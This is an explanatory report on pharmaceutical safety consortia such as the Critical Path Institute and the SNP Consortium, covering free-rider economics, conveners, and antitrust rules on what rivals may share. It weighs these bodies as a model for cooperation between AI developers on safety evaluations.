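# Drug safety consortia as a model for joint AI safety research

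## What drug safety consortia are and why they were proposed as a model for AI

A drug safety consortium is a standing body in which pharmaceutical companies that otherwise compete carry out agreed safety work together under common rules, often with a regulator, a charity or a public funder taking part. Its members may pool old results from animal studies, check one another's laboratory tests, or share parts of the machinery of clinical trials. They go on competing over the drugs themselves. Such bodies multiplied from the mid-2000s, and in 2015 a study for an AI safety charity put them forward as a pattern for joint work between AI companies. Four of them matter most here:

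- The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium brings drug companies together to check one another's methods for detecting organ damage.
- The Innovative Medicines Initiative is a €2 billion partnership between the European Commission and the European drug industry's trade federation.
- eTOX, a project of that initiative, gathered toxicology reports from company archives into one database.
- TransCelerate is an industry body through which large drug companies share parts of their trial operations, such as a database of the doctors who run trials.

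### How a drug reaches patients, and where toxicity stops it

Before a company gives a new compound to people, it must find out whether the compound can cause serious harm (toxicity). These preclinical tests use cells, computer models and animals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, requires the laboratories to follow a code of good practice. The code covers staff, equipment and written protocols, according to the FDA's *Step 2* guide for patients. The company then sends its animal and toxicity data to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold.

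Trials in people run in phases. The FDA's *Step 3* guide gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, first signs of benefit | About 33% |
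| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | 25–30% |

A fourth phase follows several thousand patients after approval. Multiplying the percentages gives six or seven survivors for every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1. Other counts are a little kinder. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?*, put the survivors at one in ten, after 10 to 15 years of work and an average cost of $1–2 billion for each approved drug. Nor has the rate improved with time: Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found average failure rates of about 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. (Several of them work for organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, but their failure rate agrees with everybody else's.)

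The share of these failures caused by toxicity depends on which stages of development are counted. Among drugs that had already reached human trials, Sun and colleagues attribute about 30% of failures between 2010 and 2017 to unmanageable toxicity and 40–50% to lack of effect. When earlier failures are included, toxicity is the more common cause. AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer once pooled their records of abandoned compounds, and Magee (2019) gives figures for 2006 to 2010 in *Why do so many promising compounds never become drugs?*, a post for a group that defends animal research. The companies dropped 40% of the compounds because of bad results in preclinical toxicology, 8% because they harmed human volunteers, 4% for lack of effect, and 32% because company priorities had changed. Using data from the same four companies, *MitoToxy assay* reports that 211 of the 356 compounds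 (59%) dropped before any human trial between 2000 and 2010 were stopped for safety.

Some of those decisions were probably wrong. Damage in a rat does not always mean damage in a person, and a company that cannot tell the difference may abandon a drug that would have been safe. Unsafe drugs also reach the market. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) reports that 28 drugs left the US market for safety reasons between 1976 and 2007. Injuries to the liver, heart and kidneys account for most withdrawals, according to *A clinical chemical atlas of xenobiotic toxicity for the Sprague–Dawley rat*.

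A safety biomarker is a measurable substance in blood, urine or tissue that signals that a drug is injuring an organ. Suppose a candidate drug harms the kidneys of rats and nobody knows whether it would harm human kidneys. With a marker that rises at the first sign of injury, the company can give volunteers a low dose, watch the marker and stop in time. As European Pharmaceutical Review points out, such a marker can rescue a drug that looked unviable only because existing tests detected human injury too late. The company still has to persuade the regulator to trust the marker. A regulator's formal statement that a test is reliable for one stated purpose is called qualification. Once a test is qualified, any company may use it for that purpose, including companies that did not help develop it.

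### Why rivals would pay for a common test

A qualified test is close to what economists call a public good, because one firm's use doesn't leave less for the others and it is hard to exclude firms that haven't paid. Suppose a test costs 20 units of money to develop and is worth 5 to each of ten firms. A firm that pays for it alone loses 15, so no firm does. If all ten split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 3 ahead, which is the case for a consortium. But a firm that stays out while the other nine fund the test can still use it, and comes out 5 ahead.

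The nine then pay about 2.22 each and gain 2.78, so on these figures they would carry on. The members' gain shrinks with each departure but stays above zero until only four are left, each paying 5 for something worth 5. Up to five firms can therefore ride free before the work stops being worthwhile for the rest, and each of the ten would like to be among those five. An agreement to start only if all ten sign would remove this temptation, since each firm would then be choosing between gaining 3 and gaining nothing. But everyone can see that nine firms would still profit from going ahead, so the threat to cancel is not very believable.

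Companies have sometimes paid for research that others could use for free. Contreras and Vertinsky describe the SNP Consortium of 1999, in which ten drug companies reportedly contributed $3 million each to a two-year, $45 million project to map small variations in the human genome. The results went into public databases, and the paying members got no early access. The companies wanted the variations made public before anyone else could patent them. Contributing was also easier because $3 million is little compared with the cost of developing a single drug.

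The arithmetic also assumes that joining costs a firm only its share of the bill. If joining also means handing over data or know-how that gives the firm an edge worth more than 3, the firm is better off with no consortium. The industry calls work "precompetitive" when this loss is nil. Rivals say they can share such work because it gives none of them an advantage in selling products. Antitrust law does not recognise the category, and Contreras and Vertinsky found no agreed definition of it. Some people in the industry define it by the kind of research, others by whether the results become public, and others by who takes part. The boundary has also moved. One ambitious proposal, Arch2POCM, would have counted everything up to and including Phase 2 trials as precompetitive.

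Companies that had long been secretive entered such arrangements mostly for financial reasons. Contreras and Vertinsky note that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Companies collaborated first on genomics, then on safety testing after the FDA began to encourage it in the mid-2000s.

### The 2015 study for the Future of Life Institute

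The AI counterpart of a drug company is a frontier AI developer, a company such as OpenAI that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The nearest counterpart of a safety test is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. As with safety tests, skilled people need a long time to design a good evaluation and show that it measures what it should, but a second developer can then adopt it with much less work.

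Gastfriend and Lee made the comparison in *Pre-competitive Collaboration in Pharma* (February 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. They surveyed eight bodies: the Innovative Medicines Initiative and its European Lead Factory, the Pistoia Alliance, the Biomarkers Consortium, the Coalition Against Major Diseases, the Center for Therapeutic Target Validation, the Accelerating Medicines Partnership and the tranSMART Foundation. Most of these exist to find drug targets, study diseases or share software. The paper has no entry for the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium or eTOX and mentions TransCelerate only in passing, so it is weaker evidence about *safety* consortia than its use as a model for AI safety might suggest.

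Some of its cases are still instructive. In the Biomarkers Consortium's first completed project, GlaxoSmithKline, Eli Lilly, Merck and Roche combined data from their separate trials of one class of diabetes drug. Statisticians at a contract research company and a US government institute analysed the pooled data and found that the blood protein adiponectin predicted how well patients' blood sugar would respond. The project ran entirely on in-kind contributions, such as staff time and data, rather than cash. The Pistoia Alliance, which wanted a shared outside service for storing confidential gene sequences, had the telecoms company AT&T try to break into the candidate systems before anyone relied on them.

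The obstacles Gastfriend and Lee list are largely about people and contracts. They quote a workshop record in which a Pfizer executive said that two of the consortia had each taken at least 18 months to get going, because so many parties had to agree on one contract. Newcomers may want full membership for a smaller contribution. Academics want papers, while companies want products. Members argue over who will own the resulting patents and where shared research ends and competition begins, and they worry about leaking trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. The study recommends keeping the entry fee low and having an impartial party run the discussions. Seven companies paid $250,000 each into a Massachusetts neuroscience consortium, which could keep its fee that low because academic laboratories did much of the work.

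Gastfriend and Lee discuss AI in one paragraph, at the end of their executive summary. They advise the institute to think of AI safety research as a public good for the industry. Developers could pool money and in-kind resources and share the results out of self-interest, since each would pay less. They would prefer an "IP-free zone", an area of research where nobody claims patents or other intellectual property. Failing that, the consortium could own the results and license them to its members. Gastfriend and Lee also suggest prizes as an alternative to grants.

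The study does not work out how these proposals affect free-riding, and their effects differ. An IP-free zone saves months of legal argument, but it leaves the firm that stayed out with its full gain of 5. Ownership by the consortium lets the members refuse that firm a licence or charge it for one, but this keeps a safety test from a developer that may need it badly. Prizes change how researchers get paid but do not settle who provides the money. The study is also an overview, drawn largely from workshop summaries, trade journals and the consortia's own descriptions. It offers ideas worth trying, but very little evidence that any of the eight bodies achieved more than its members would have managed separately.

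### The 2019 papers on cooperation between AI developers

Four years later three researchers then at OpenAI came at the problem from the side of competition. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that developers racing to be first may each spend less on safety than they would like to, because each expects the others to cut corners. Economists call this a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each has reason not to. The paper reduces it to two companies and four payoffs. Write *a* for what a company gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If *p* is the company's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate, cooperating is rational when

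*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

This condition is easier to satisfy when trust (*p*) is higher, the shared gain (*a*) is larger, the loss from cooperating alone (*b*) is smaller, the reward for exploiting the other (*c*) is smaller, or the outcome when nobody cooperates (*d*) is worse.

The ten drug firms fit the same formula if the other nine count as one player. Then *a* is 3, *b* is −15, *c* is 5 and *d* is 0, and no value of *p* satisfies the inequality. Even a firm that is certain the others will pay does better by keeping its money, so trust alone won't persuade firms to join. If the consortium owns the test and licenses it only to members, the outsider's payoff *c* falls to 0, and joining makes sense once *p* is above five sixths. If members also owe nothing until all have signed, *b* rises to 0 and any chance of success is enough. Gastfriend and Lee's licensing idea therefore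 gives firms a stronger reason to join, as well as settling patent disputes.

Askell and colleagues say a developer cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing on everything else, which is broader than helping to fund a test. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short public summary, makes the same point. Joint research is one of four strategies Askell and colleagues propose, alongside correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. A shared solution to a safety problem reduces both what a company gives up by being careful and what it gains by being careless. Joint research also lets rivals see who is working on what. The topics they suggest include common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research, and formal verification, which means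 proving mathematically that a system has a given property. They concede that results and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, given how much they gain from reaching the market first. The most plausible answer they give is that regulation, liability and the market have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Regulation also makes a shared test more valuable. A drug company must have toxicity data before the FDA will let it dose volunteers, so a better toxicity test saves it money on work it must do anyway. Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI in 2019. An evaluation that no one is required to run may be worth much less than 5 to a developer, and if it is worth less than 2, ten developers would have no reason to split a bill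 of 20.

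## Finding a convener: the FDA's Critical Path Initiative

A consortium needs a convener, a body that brings rivals together, sets the rules for their meetings and runs the joint work. American drug companies got one for safety testing largely because their regulator wanted it. The effort began with the FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004), a report on why so few new medicines were reaching patients. The work that followed became the Critical Path Initiative, named after the agency's term for the route from laboratory prototype to approved product.

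### What the FDA asked for in 2004

The FDA complained that safety testing had not kept up with advances in biology. Most of the tools companies used to judge safety were decades old. Animal studies had a good record of protecting volunteers in early trials, but they were slow, used a lot of the compound, raised false alarms and could miss the problem that later stopped a drug. One company estimated that liver damage discovered during human trials had cost it more than $2 billion in ten years. The agency quoted an estimate that the success rate of compounds entering Phase 1 had fallen from about 14% to 8%.

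The FDA rejected suggestions to lower safety standards. It argued that better tests would do more good, since regulators who have to rely on imprecise tests tend to set cautious standards.

The FDA also had a reason to put itself forward, because its reviewers read every company's files and can see the same problem recur across companies, while each company knows only why its own drugs failed. Those files are confidential, so the FDA proposed to publish a list of the most pressing problems instead and invited companies and universities to work on them together. The resulting tests would be open to everyone, and no company had to take part. According to a later FDA funding notice, the list came out in 2006.

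The agency had already tried something similar with digital mammography. A study of whether digital images were more accurate than film would need about 40,000 patients, too many for any manufacturer to manage alone. The FDA proposed that four manufacturers each study 10,000 under a common protocol. The National Cancer Institute agreed to conduct the study and shared the cost with the companies. Each company could still use the results for its own machine.

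### A non-profit in Tucson

The FDA, the University of Arizona and the research institute SRI International planned a separate non-profit to run the new work. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Planning “Institute For Global Pharmaceutical Development” Consortium* described it as modelled on an existing centre for food processing and packaging. It became the Critical Path Institute, or C-Path, which opened in Tucson in 2005 with five or six employees under Raymond Woosley, a former dean of the university's medical school. Woosley recalled in BizTucson's *Critical Path Institute* that some people tried to take the programme to California, and others in Washington told him it would never survive so far from the capital.

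The FDA provided start-up money for the institute, but so did Science Foundation Arizona and the Flinn Foundation, a Phoenix grant-maker, according to Flinn's *Critical Path Institute*. Local businesses and private individuals also helped, according to C-Path's *20 Years of Improving Lives. Together*. Contreras and Vertinsky therefore give the agency a little too much credit when they write that it formed the institute.

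Because the convener stood outside the FDA, it could more easily take money from companies whose drugs the FDA reviews. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010) called the arrangement "neutral funding". Companies paid fees for research, and the rest of the money came from the FDA, a second federal health agency and foundations. Congress later wrote the model into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical Path Public-Private Partnerships*, the FDA may sign partnership agreements with universities and tax-exempt charities that have the right expertise, but not with ordinary trade associations. The partner may take a drug company's money for a project only if it assures the FDA that no funder will influence the results.

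Agency scientists advise C-Path's consortia but do not govern them. Woosley's slides on the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, C-Path's body for safety biomarkers, list drug companies as members and the FDA and its European counterpart as advisers. C-Path's *Annual Report* (2025) lists two "FDA Advisors" to the board separately from its directors. C-Path also attaches a disclaimer to its work that the contents are not official FDA views or an endorsement. But agency staff can do more than advise, because the FDA notice also allows projects in which they work hands-on with the grantee, at the agency's own expense.

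### What the regulator brings

The FDA provided these meetings with a list of problems, neutral ground, a promise to consider the result, and an observer. A non-profit or trade body could have provided some of these without the FDA.

Either could draw up a list by asking companies what goes wrong, but companies would admit only what they chose to. The FDA had the advantage of basing its list on files that companies must submit.

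A non-profit's main strength as a convener is its neutrality, since it neither sells drugs nor approves them. A trade body is neutral among its own members at most, and academics, patients and small firms outside it have less reason to trust it. The regulator's contribution is to get people to take part, because a drug company would probably hesitate to decline an invitation that senior officials publicly support. The US health secretary, the FDA commissioner and the agency's deputy commissioner, Janet Woodcock, announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium together. Woodcock called it a "shining example" of the work the agency wanted to see, according to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*.

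Only the regulator can promise to consider the result. Take the test from the earlier example, which costs ten firms 2 each and is worth 5 to each of them. It is worth 5 only if the FDA accepts data from it. If the firms put the chance of acceptance at 40%, the test is worth 2 on average and they gain nothing by paying for it. The FDA does not promise to say yes, but it can tell a consortium early on what evidence it will want, and that improves the odds. (AI developers have no equivalent regulator to make such a promise.)

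Agency scientists who attend as observers can warn the members when a study is heading towards data that the FDA won't accept. Their presence probably also discourages talk of prices and product plans. A non-profit or trade body can have its own chair or lawyer in the room to discourage such talk, though a trade body's lawyer works for the companies. The FDA does not enforce antitrust law, so having its staff in the room does not make a conversation legal. The agency's scientists may also make the members less frank, since a company has to discuss its failed drug in front of the agency that will rule on its next one.

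### Three kinds of convener

A regulator-backed non-profit such as C-Path makes most sense when the product is a test that the regulator must accept. Public money also makes the group harder to break up. Suppose the government pays 8 of the 20 that the test costs. Ten firms then pay 1.2 each, and the work remains worthwhile with as few as three firms, each paying 4 for something worth 5, compared with five firms without public money. A firm still does better by staying out, but it saves only 1.2 instead of 2, so free-riding is less tempting and less damaging.

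The second possible convener is a foundation attached to a research agency. The Biomarkers Consortium, whose diabetes project came up earlier, belongs to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that raises private money to support the government's main medical research agency. Participants at its launch included the FDA, patient groups, industry and the agency that runs Medicare, according to The Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Should Follow GMP Model, FDA's Woodcock Says*. This arrangement links companies to government scientists whose agency does not approve drugs and so will not rule on the result. It also includes an agency that will eventually pay for medicines. But the research agency cannot qualify a test, so the consortium has to apply to the FDA like anyone else. In 2018 it did so jointly with C-Path, and the FDA qualified a set of kidney biomarkers based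 on their combined data.

Companies can also own the convener, as they do with TransCelerate. The firms that pay then decide what to work on, and they don't have to wait for a public budget. This suits work whose results companies can adopt without anyone's permission, such as sharing records of the doctors who run trials. This arrangement is weaker where outsiders have to trust the findings, though a regulator can add some credibility without running the project. Contreras and Vertinsky describe the international Serious Adverse Events Consortium, which companies funded jointly to find and publish genetic markers for dangerous drug reactions. The FDA supported it publicly because the subject was central to the agency's mission.

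The regulator-backed non-profit looks like the best of these conveners for a new safety test, because so much of the test's value depends on acceptance. This judgement is based on how the bodies are designed, and nobody seems to have tested it by running the same project under two kinds of convener.

### How the arrangement can fail

C-Path still depends heavily on the FDA, which helped to start it. In the fiscal year to June 2025 the FDA and its parent department provided $20.7 million, or 43% of C-Path's funding, and non-government sources provided $27.3 million, according to C-Path's *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025). Expenses that year were $40.2 million, so the non-government money would have covered about two-thirds of them. Without the FDA's money, though, some of those expenses would have disappeared, because the agency pays for particular projects. Very little of C-Path's federal money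 comes from other agencies. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 374833* (2025), a copy of the federal audit record, shows that C-Path spent $18.69 million of federal money that year, of which $18.54 million came from the FDA.

The main agreement with the FDA grew from $2.1 million in 2014 to $97.8 million ten years later, according to the federal awards database HigherGov. *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships*, AI Analytics' copy of the government's grant entry, lists August 2029 as the end of the current period. The only new federal money C-Path announced in the summer of 2026 was a $1.9 million Defense Department grant for muscular dystrophy research, reported in August (C-Path, 2026).

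The FDA and C-Path depend on each other. When their agreement was due for renewal, the FDA's *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships Clinical Trials Optional* (2023) named C-Path as the eligible applicant for a single award of $20 million. The agency has since offered other partnership money more widely, with up to three grantees in each of two categories. It asks applicants how they will find lasting funds elsewhere.

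In 2012 Woosley's successor, Carolyn Compton, changed the rules so that fees from drug companies could pay for C-Path's overheads. She explained in Citeline's *Critical Path Institute’s New Business Model* that government funding was drying up. The change made C-Path depend less on the federal government and more on the companies, and it gave up part of what Woosley had meant by neutral funding.

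Another danger is that the regulator ends up judging work it helped to shape. In Woosley's diagram of a typical project, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency give advice at two points and then review the result. Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015), in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, defend this closeness. They argue that when the FDA approves a drug, one company collects the profits while the agency takes on a risk to public health, but a qualified test benefits companies, regulators and patients together. They add that the agencies keep their independent judgement during the review. All three worked for C-Path, and they don't address the possibility that companies could share an interest in a lenient test, since one that misses real injuries would let every member's drugs through more easily. But companies also have a reason to want injuries caught, because a drug that turns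 out to be toxic late in development costs its maker far more than one that fails early.

There are signs of both closeness and distance. In 2014 the two agencies created the Letter of Support for promising biomarkers that were not ready to be qualified. The idea came partly from discussions with the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which then received the first letter. On the other hand, the FDA took more than two years, from September 2022 to December 2024, just to accept a plan for qualifying another kidney panel. That suggests the FDA does not approve submissions automatically, although a slow review isn't necessarily independent. It would be safer to give the final review to staff who had not advised the project.

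The last danger is that new leaders lose interest. Mark McClellan, the commissioner who had requested the 2004 report, was already leaving for another job when it appeared (BioWorld, 2004). In January 2006, Pharmaceutical Executive's *What Ever Happened to Critical Path* (2006) criticized the lack of news about the initiative. Woodcock replied that the work was under way and that many worthwhile things cannot happen quickly. She had led the writing of the 2004 report, she helped to launch the safety consortium, and she was still advising C-Path's board in 2025. The initiative seems to have lasted in large part because she outlasted several commissioners, and another regulator could not count on having someone like her.

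A law, a multi-year contract and a convener with its own board offer stronger protection, and all three are now in use. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency again had a temporary head. Some analysts expect it to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term. C-Path's agreement runs until about seven months after that term ends, but the FDA's support still depends on available funding.

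## Deciding what rivals may share and keeping them to it

Once a convener has brought rival companies together, the companies need to know what they may tell each other. Consortia usually let them share anything "precompetitive", but the word has no settled meaning, so consortia also set rules about topics, meetings, staff and the release of results.

### Three tests that give different answers

Most of the definitions Contreras and Vertinsky collected depend on the stage of the research, the type of information, or the absence of a competitive advantage.

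The stage test counts early work as precompetitive. In 2010 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, put basic research, preclinical research on drug targets and "the early stages of clinical testing" in this category. The test is easy to apply because everyone knows which phase a drug has reached. But a company chooses which protein to target at the start of its research, and that choice may be its most valuable secret.

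The type test separates general tools from particular products. Janet Woodcock of the FDA made this distinction when she described precompetitive research as work that improves tools and techniques without developing a specific product. The distinction is hard to apply when one company's tool is another company's product. For example, drug companies may regard a piece of laboratory technology as a common need, while the firms that make it compete hard to sell it.

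Under the advantage test, companies may share whatever gives none of them an edge. The Pistoia Alliance speaks of data that are "essential to innovation, but provide little competitive advantage". This is closest to what companies actually worry about. However, only the owner of the data can judge what edge they give, and it has to judge before it knows what its rivals would do with them. Barrett (2023), in *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development*, notes that the boundary varies between companies, and a Pfizer executive whom Contreras and Vertinsky cite expected it to move within his own. (It would be harder still to apply this test to AI, where safety research often overlaps with work that makes models more capable.)

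Other definitions depend on what happens to the results. In *Precompetitive Collaboration Drives Pharma Industry Innovation*, an article about a network of drug companies called the IQ Consortium, Faul (2020) requires the improvement to become broadly available to the public, but counts selling a new product as one way to do this. Such a definition also doesn't specify what members may tell each other while they work together.

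Suppose a company abandons an arthritis drug because it injured patients' livers in a Phase 2 trial, while a rival is developing a drug that acts on the same protein. May the company show the rival its data?

- By stage, probably not, since Phase 2 is no longer early. Under the broader Arch2POCM boundary, it could.
- By type, the file has to be split. The liver readings may teach something about liver injury in general, but the compound's structure and dose belong to one product.
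- By advantage, the answer seems to be yes, because the company has no sales left to lose. Yet the rival would learn to check livers early, or to give up, and might save years of work that the first company had to pay for. If the first company has a second drug of the same family in its laboratories, it is also giving away a lead.

Contreras and Vertinsky work through two hypothetical agreements to share data from failed drugs. In one, three biotechnology firms account for 75% of the industry's spending on treatments for a rare lung cancer. They swap old trial data to narrow down the approaches worth pursuing, but they keep the results to themselves and leave out two smaller competitors. In the other, six companies with 65% of private Alzheimer's research share their failed trials with any firm that joins on the same terms. The lung cancer agreement worries Contreras and Vertinsky much more,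 although both groups share the same kind of data. They also have doubts about the Alzheimer's agreement, because a small firm must hand over its own data and license its patents to join, and it may have little else to compete with. Rules on sharing therefore need to consider who may join, what they must give up to join and who sees the results, as well as the kind of data involved.

### How the line moved towards products

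Three consortia described by Contreras and Vertinsky show the boundary moving over 15 years:

| | SNP Consortium | International Serious Adverse Events Consortium | Accelerating Medicines Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | 1999 | 2007 | 2014 |
| **Members** | Ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity; later IBM, Motorola and Amersham | By 2016, nine drug companies, two technology firms, a US hospital network and the Wellcome Trust | Ten drug companies, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the FDA, patient groups and research foundations |
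| **Subject** | Small variations in the human genome | Genetic markers for serious drug reactions | Drug targets for Alzheimer's, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus |
| **Release of results** | Public databases, with no early access for members | Open to users who agree not to patent the markers | Public, and members must wait for publication before using them in their own drug programmes |

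The SNP Consortium was the easiest to justify because no company had to open its archives. Members supplied money and helped manage the project, while academic researchers did the mapping. The consortium originally aimed to find up to 300,000 genetic variations. By 2001 researchers had catalogued 1.4 million, helped by a large amount of data from the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The consortium barred its researchers from patenting what they found. It also filed its own patent applications, which put the variations on record at the US patent office, but never took them through to a patent. This made it hard for anyone else to claim the map, but members could still patent drugs and diagnostic tests they developed with it.

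The Serious Adverse Events Consortium copied this patent strategy, but its research bore much more directly on companies' products. Severe drug reactions are rare and scattered around the world, and doctors often misdiagnose them. Chemically related drugs from different companies may cause the same reaction. Researchers therefore needed to pool cases and DNA samples from patients harmed by drugs, some of which were still on sale. A marker that identifies the patients at risk could rescue a drug or shrink its market, so the companies had more at stake than in a map of the genome. Six companies paid for a preliminary round of research, and three more joined afterward.

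Contreras was legal counsel to both bodies, so he knows their rules first-hand, but he is hardly a neutral judge of how well those rules worked.

The Accelerating Medicines Partnership went further by bringing rivals together to decide which proteins are worth targeting with drugs. Negotiations took more than two years. NIH committed $121.5 million over five years, the companies $110.6 million and patient groups $1.6 million. In the Alzheimer's project, researchers look for markers of the disease's progress in four clinical trials, study shared brain tissue and test the partners' compounds against new targets. Francis Collins, then head of NIH, wanted companies to stop wasting money "chasing duds". He said the industry could compete at full strength once the results were out.

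The three consortia justified their sharing in different ways. The SNP Consortium could argue that a map of human variation is a long way from any drug. The partnership's list of promising targets is closer to one, so the partnership relies much more on its release rule. This rule prevents members from using the results privately before outsiders can see them, although members' scientists will probably understand the data sooner. It doesn't reduce the risk that ten companies agree on the same targets and are all wrong.

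Other bodies have set different limits on what members share. The European Lead Factory, which began in 2013 with seven drug companies among its 30 partners, shares the compounds themselves through a joint library. Gastfriend and Lee thought this pushed the traditional boundary on sharing. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium is less open with its results than the three bodies in the table. According to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*, a company may patent a safety test that comes out of the joint work if it gives the other members access. This rule does not guarantee access for outsiders.

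### The rules of the room

The first safeguard is a written scope for each project. The Biomarkers Consortium's *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles* (2020) require the executive committee to approve a project's plan before work starts. The plan must state the objectives, the participants, the beginning and ending milestones, and which results will become public and when. Members must also disclose any patents the project is likely to need. Any old data that companies share should be "limited and sufficient to achieve the goals of the project", so a member can't ask to see a rival's whole archive just because part of it might be useful. A lawyer for the foundation that runs the consortium checks the agreement on data and patents before the members accept it.

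The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI) is a non-profit through which drug, chemical and consumer-goods companies study safety questions with academics and regulators. The antitrust statement in its member handbook (HESI, 2013) forbids participants to discuss "prices or pricing policies, or any marketing policy" that affects prices. They also may not divide up customers, organise boycotts, exchange information about costs or coerce members into adopting a policy.

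A less obvious ban stops members from using meetings to "Resolve problems unique to a single member or a small, select group of members". If only one company's drug causes a certain kind of kidney damage, the others can't help without discussing that drug, and the joint budget would pay for work on one firm's product. Training slides from HESI (2014) shorten the rule to "No product or company specific issues."

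HESI's list omits future product plans, which are probably the most sensitive thing a drug company's scientists know. Contreras and Vertinsky would explicitly ban sharing them, along with marketing and pricing information. *Collective initiatives among competitors* (2024), the French drug company Sanofi's guide for its employees, covers innovation strategy and plans to enter or leave a market. Under Sanofi's test, information is commercially sensitive only if it meets five conditions, including that it is confidential, matters to competitors' strategy, and can be traced to a particular company or product. This test is more useful than the word "precompetitive" because it suggests how to make information safe to share. Publishing information ends its confidentiality, and pooling it with other companies' data can remove the link to its source.

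Someone has to enforce the limits on what rivals may share. Sanofi tells its staff to join only groups that have agendas, minutes, a reminder of the law at the start of each meeting and a named person who watches for violations. A lawyer takes part in every board meeting of the Serious Adverse Events Consortium. ABPI's *Competition law rules and procedures*, which the British drug industry's trade association wrote for its members, warns that it can be illegal to sit through an anticompetitive discussion without objecting. PACT's *Anti-Trust Statement* (2024), from a consortium that studies clinical trials run partly outside hospitals and clinics, asks members to raise any doubt about a discussion and resolve it together. The same rules apply to informal conversations, such as those during coffee breaks. Sanofi reminds employees that investigators can seize WhatsApp chats, private email and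 even minutes written by AI.

Contreras and Vertinsky recommend several further rules:

- **Separate staff.** People who work on a company's secret programmes may have to stay out of related joint work. This is the most expensive rule to follow, because the toxicologist who knows most about a type of injury is often the one whose drug causes it. A small company may have nobody else to send.
- **Independent leadership.** The chair and the lawyer should not work for any member. At the SNP Consortium the independent chairman was also the only employee.
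- **Limited duration.** Most drug consortia organise their work into projects or phases of no more than five years, and a collaboration of ten years or more may start to look like a merger. A standing body can meet this rule by giving each project its own end date.
- **Open entry and easy exit.** Any company with relevant expertise should be able to join unless there is a good reason to refuse it, and members should be free to leave.
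- **Public results.** Prompt release puts members and outsiders on an equal footing and makes up for some of the harm if membership has to stay small.

Few consortia seem to publish how often members break such rules, so it is hard to say which rules work best. Public release is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can see whether the data appeared on time.

### Sorting a toxicologist's papers

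A hypothetical toxicologist is packing for a consortium meeting about kidney injury and has eight items to consider. The project has a written scope, and a third party is available to hold confidential data. This third party, often called an honest broker, takes in each company's material and controls who may see it. eTOX later refined this arrangement by sorting data into classes of confidentiality.

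| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Method for measuring a protein in rat urine | Share | It works for any drug. The company should first disclose any patent on it. |
| Normal readings from untreated rats | Share | The animals received no drug, so the readings reveal nothing about one. |
| A published study of the company's own marketed drug | Share | Rivals can read it already. The discussion must stay with the published findings. |
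| Animal study of a compound abandoned six years ago | Third party | The kidney findings are useful to everyone, but the structure may point to newer compounds. |
| Number of drugs the company dropped last year because of kidney damage | Third party | An industry total helps to set priorities, while one company's figure exposes weakness in its pipeline. |
| Early signs of kidney damage from a drug now in Phase 2 | Do not share | Rivals could change their own plans in response. |
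| Planned start date of the company's next human trial | Do not share | It is a product plan, and the project doesn't need it. |
| Price the company pays a contract laboratory for rat studies | Do not share | It is a cost. The consortium can get its own quotation for joint work. |

The Phase 2 drug is the uncomfortable case, because the warning might protect somebody. But the company still has to report a serious danger to the regulator and to the doctors running the trial, who can act on it without rivals discussing each other's products.

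The abandoned compound could fall into any of the three groups. If the company has already published the structure and the findings, the toxicologist can share the study. If a close relative of the compound is about to enter human trials, even using a third party may be too risky, since an expert might recognise the chemical family from the pattern of injury.

Sending figures through a third party hides each company's figures only if enough companies contribute. Suppose two companies report how many drugs they dropped, and the third party announces a total of ten. A company that dropped six knows that the other dropped four. If a third company contributes and the total is 15, the first knows only that the other two dropped nine between them. But two companies that share their numbers with each other can still work out the third company's, so three contributors is the minimum. The Biomarkers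 Consortium has its members consult an antitrust lawyer about how far to combine their old data, which should also be "anonymized for company/institution source" before analysis.

### How a breach or a widening scope would show

An open breach tends to leave a written record. The minutes may show a topic that was not on the agenda, or an objection from somebody who then left the room. In an example from Sanofi, an employee chats with a competitor, and the competitor then emails a summary to a manager. That email is evidence even if nobody acted on it.

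Companies' behaviour after a meeting is harder to interpret. If two companies drop similar drugs a month later, one may have tipped off the other, or both may have read the same discouraging paper. Good minutes help an innocent company as much as an investigator, and if the minutes were missing for that one meeting, it would look bad for everyone involved.

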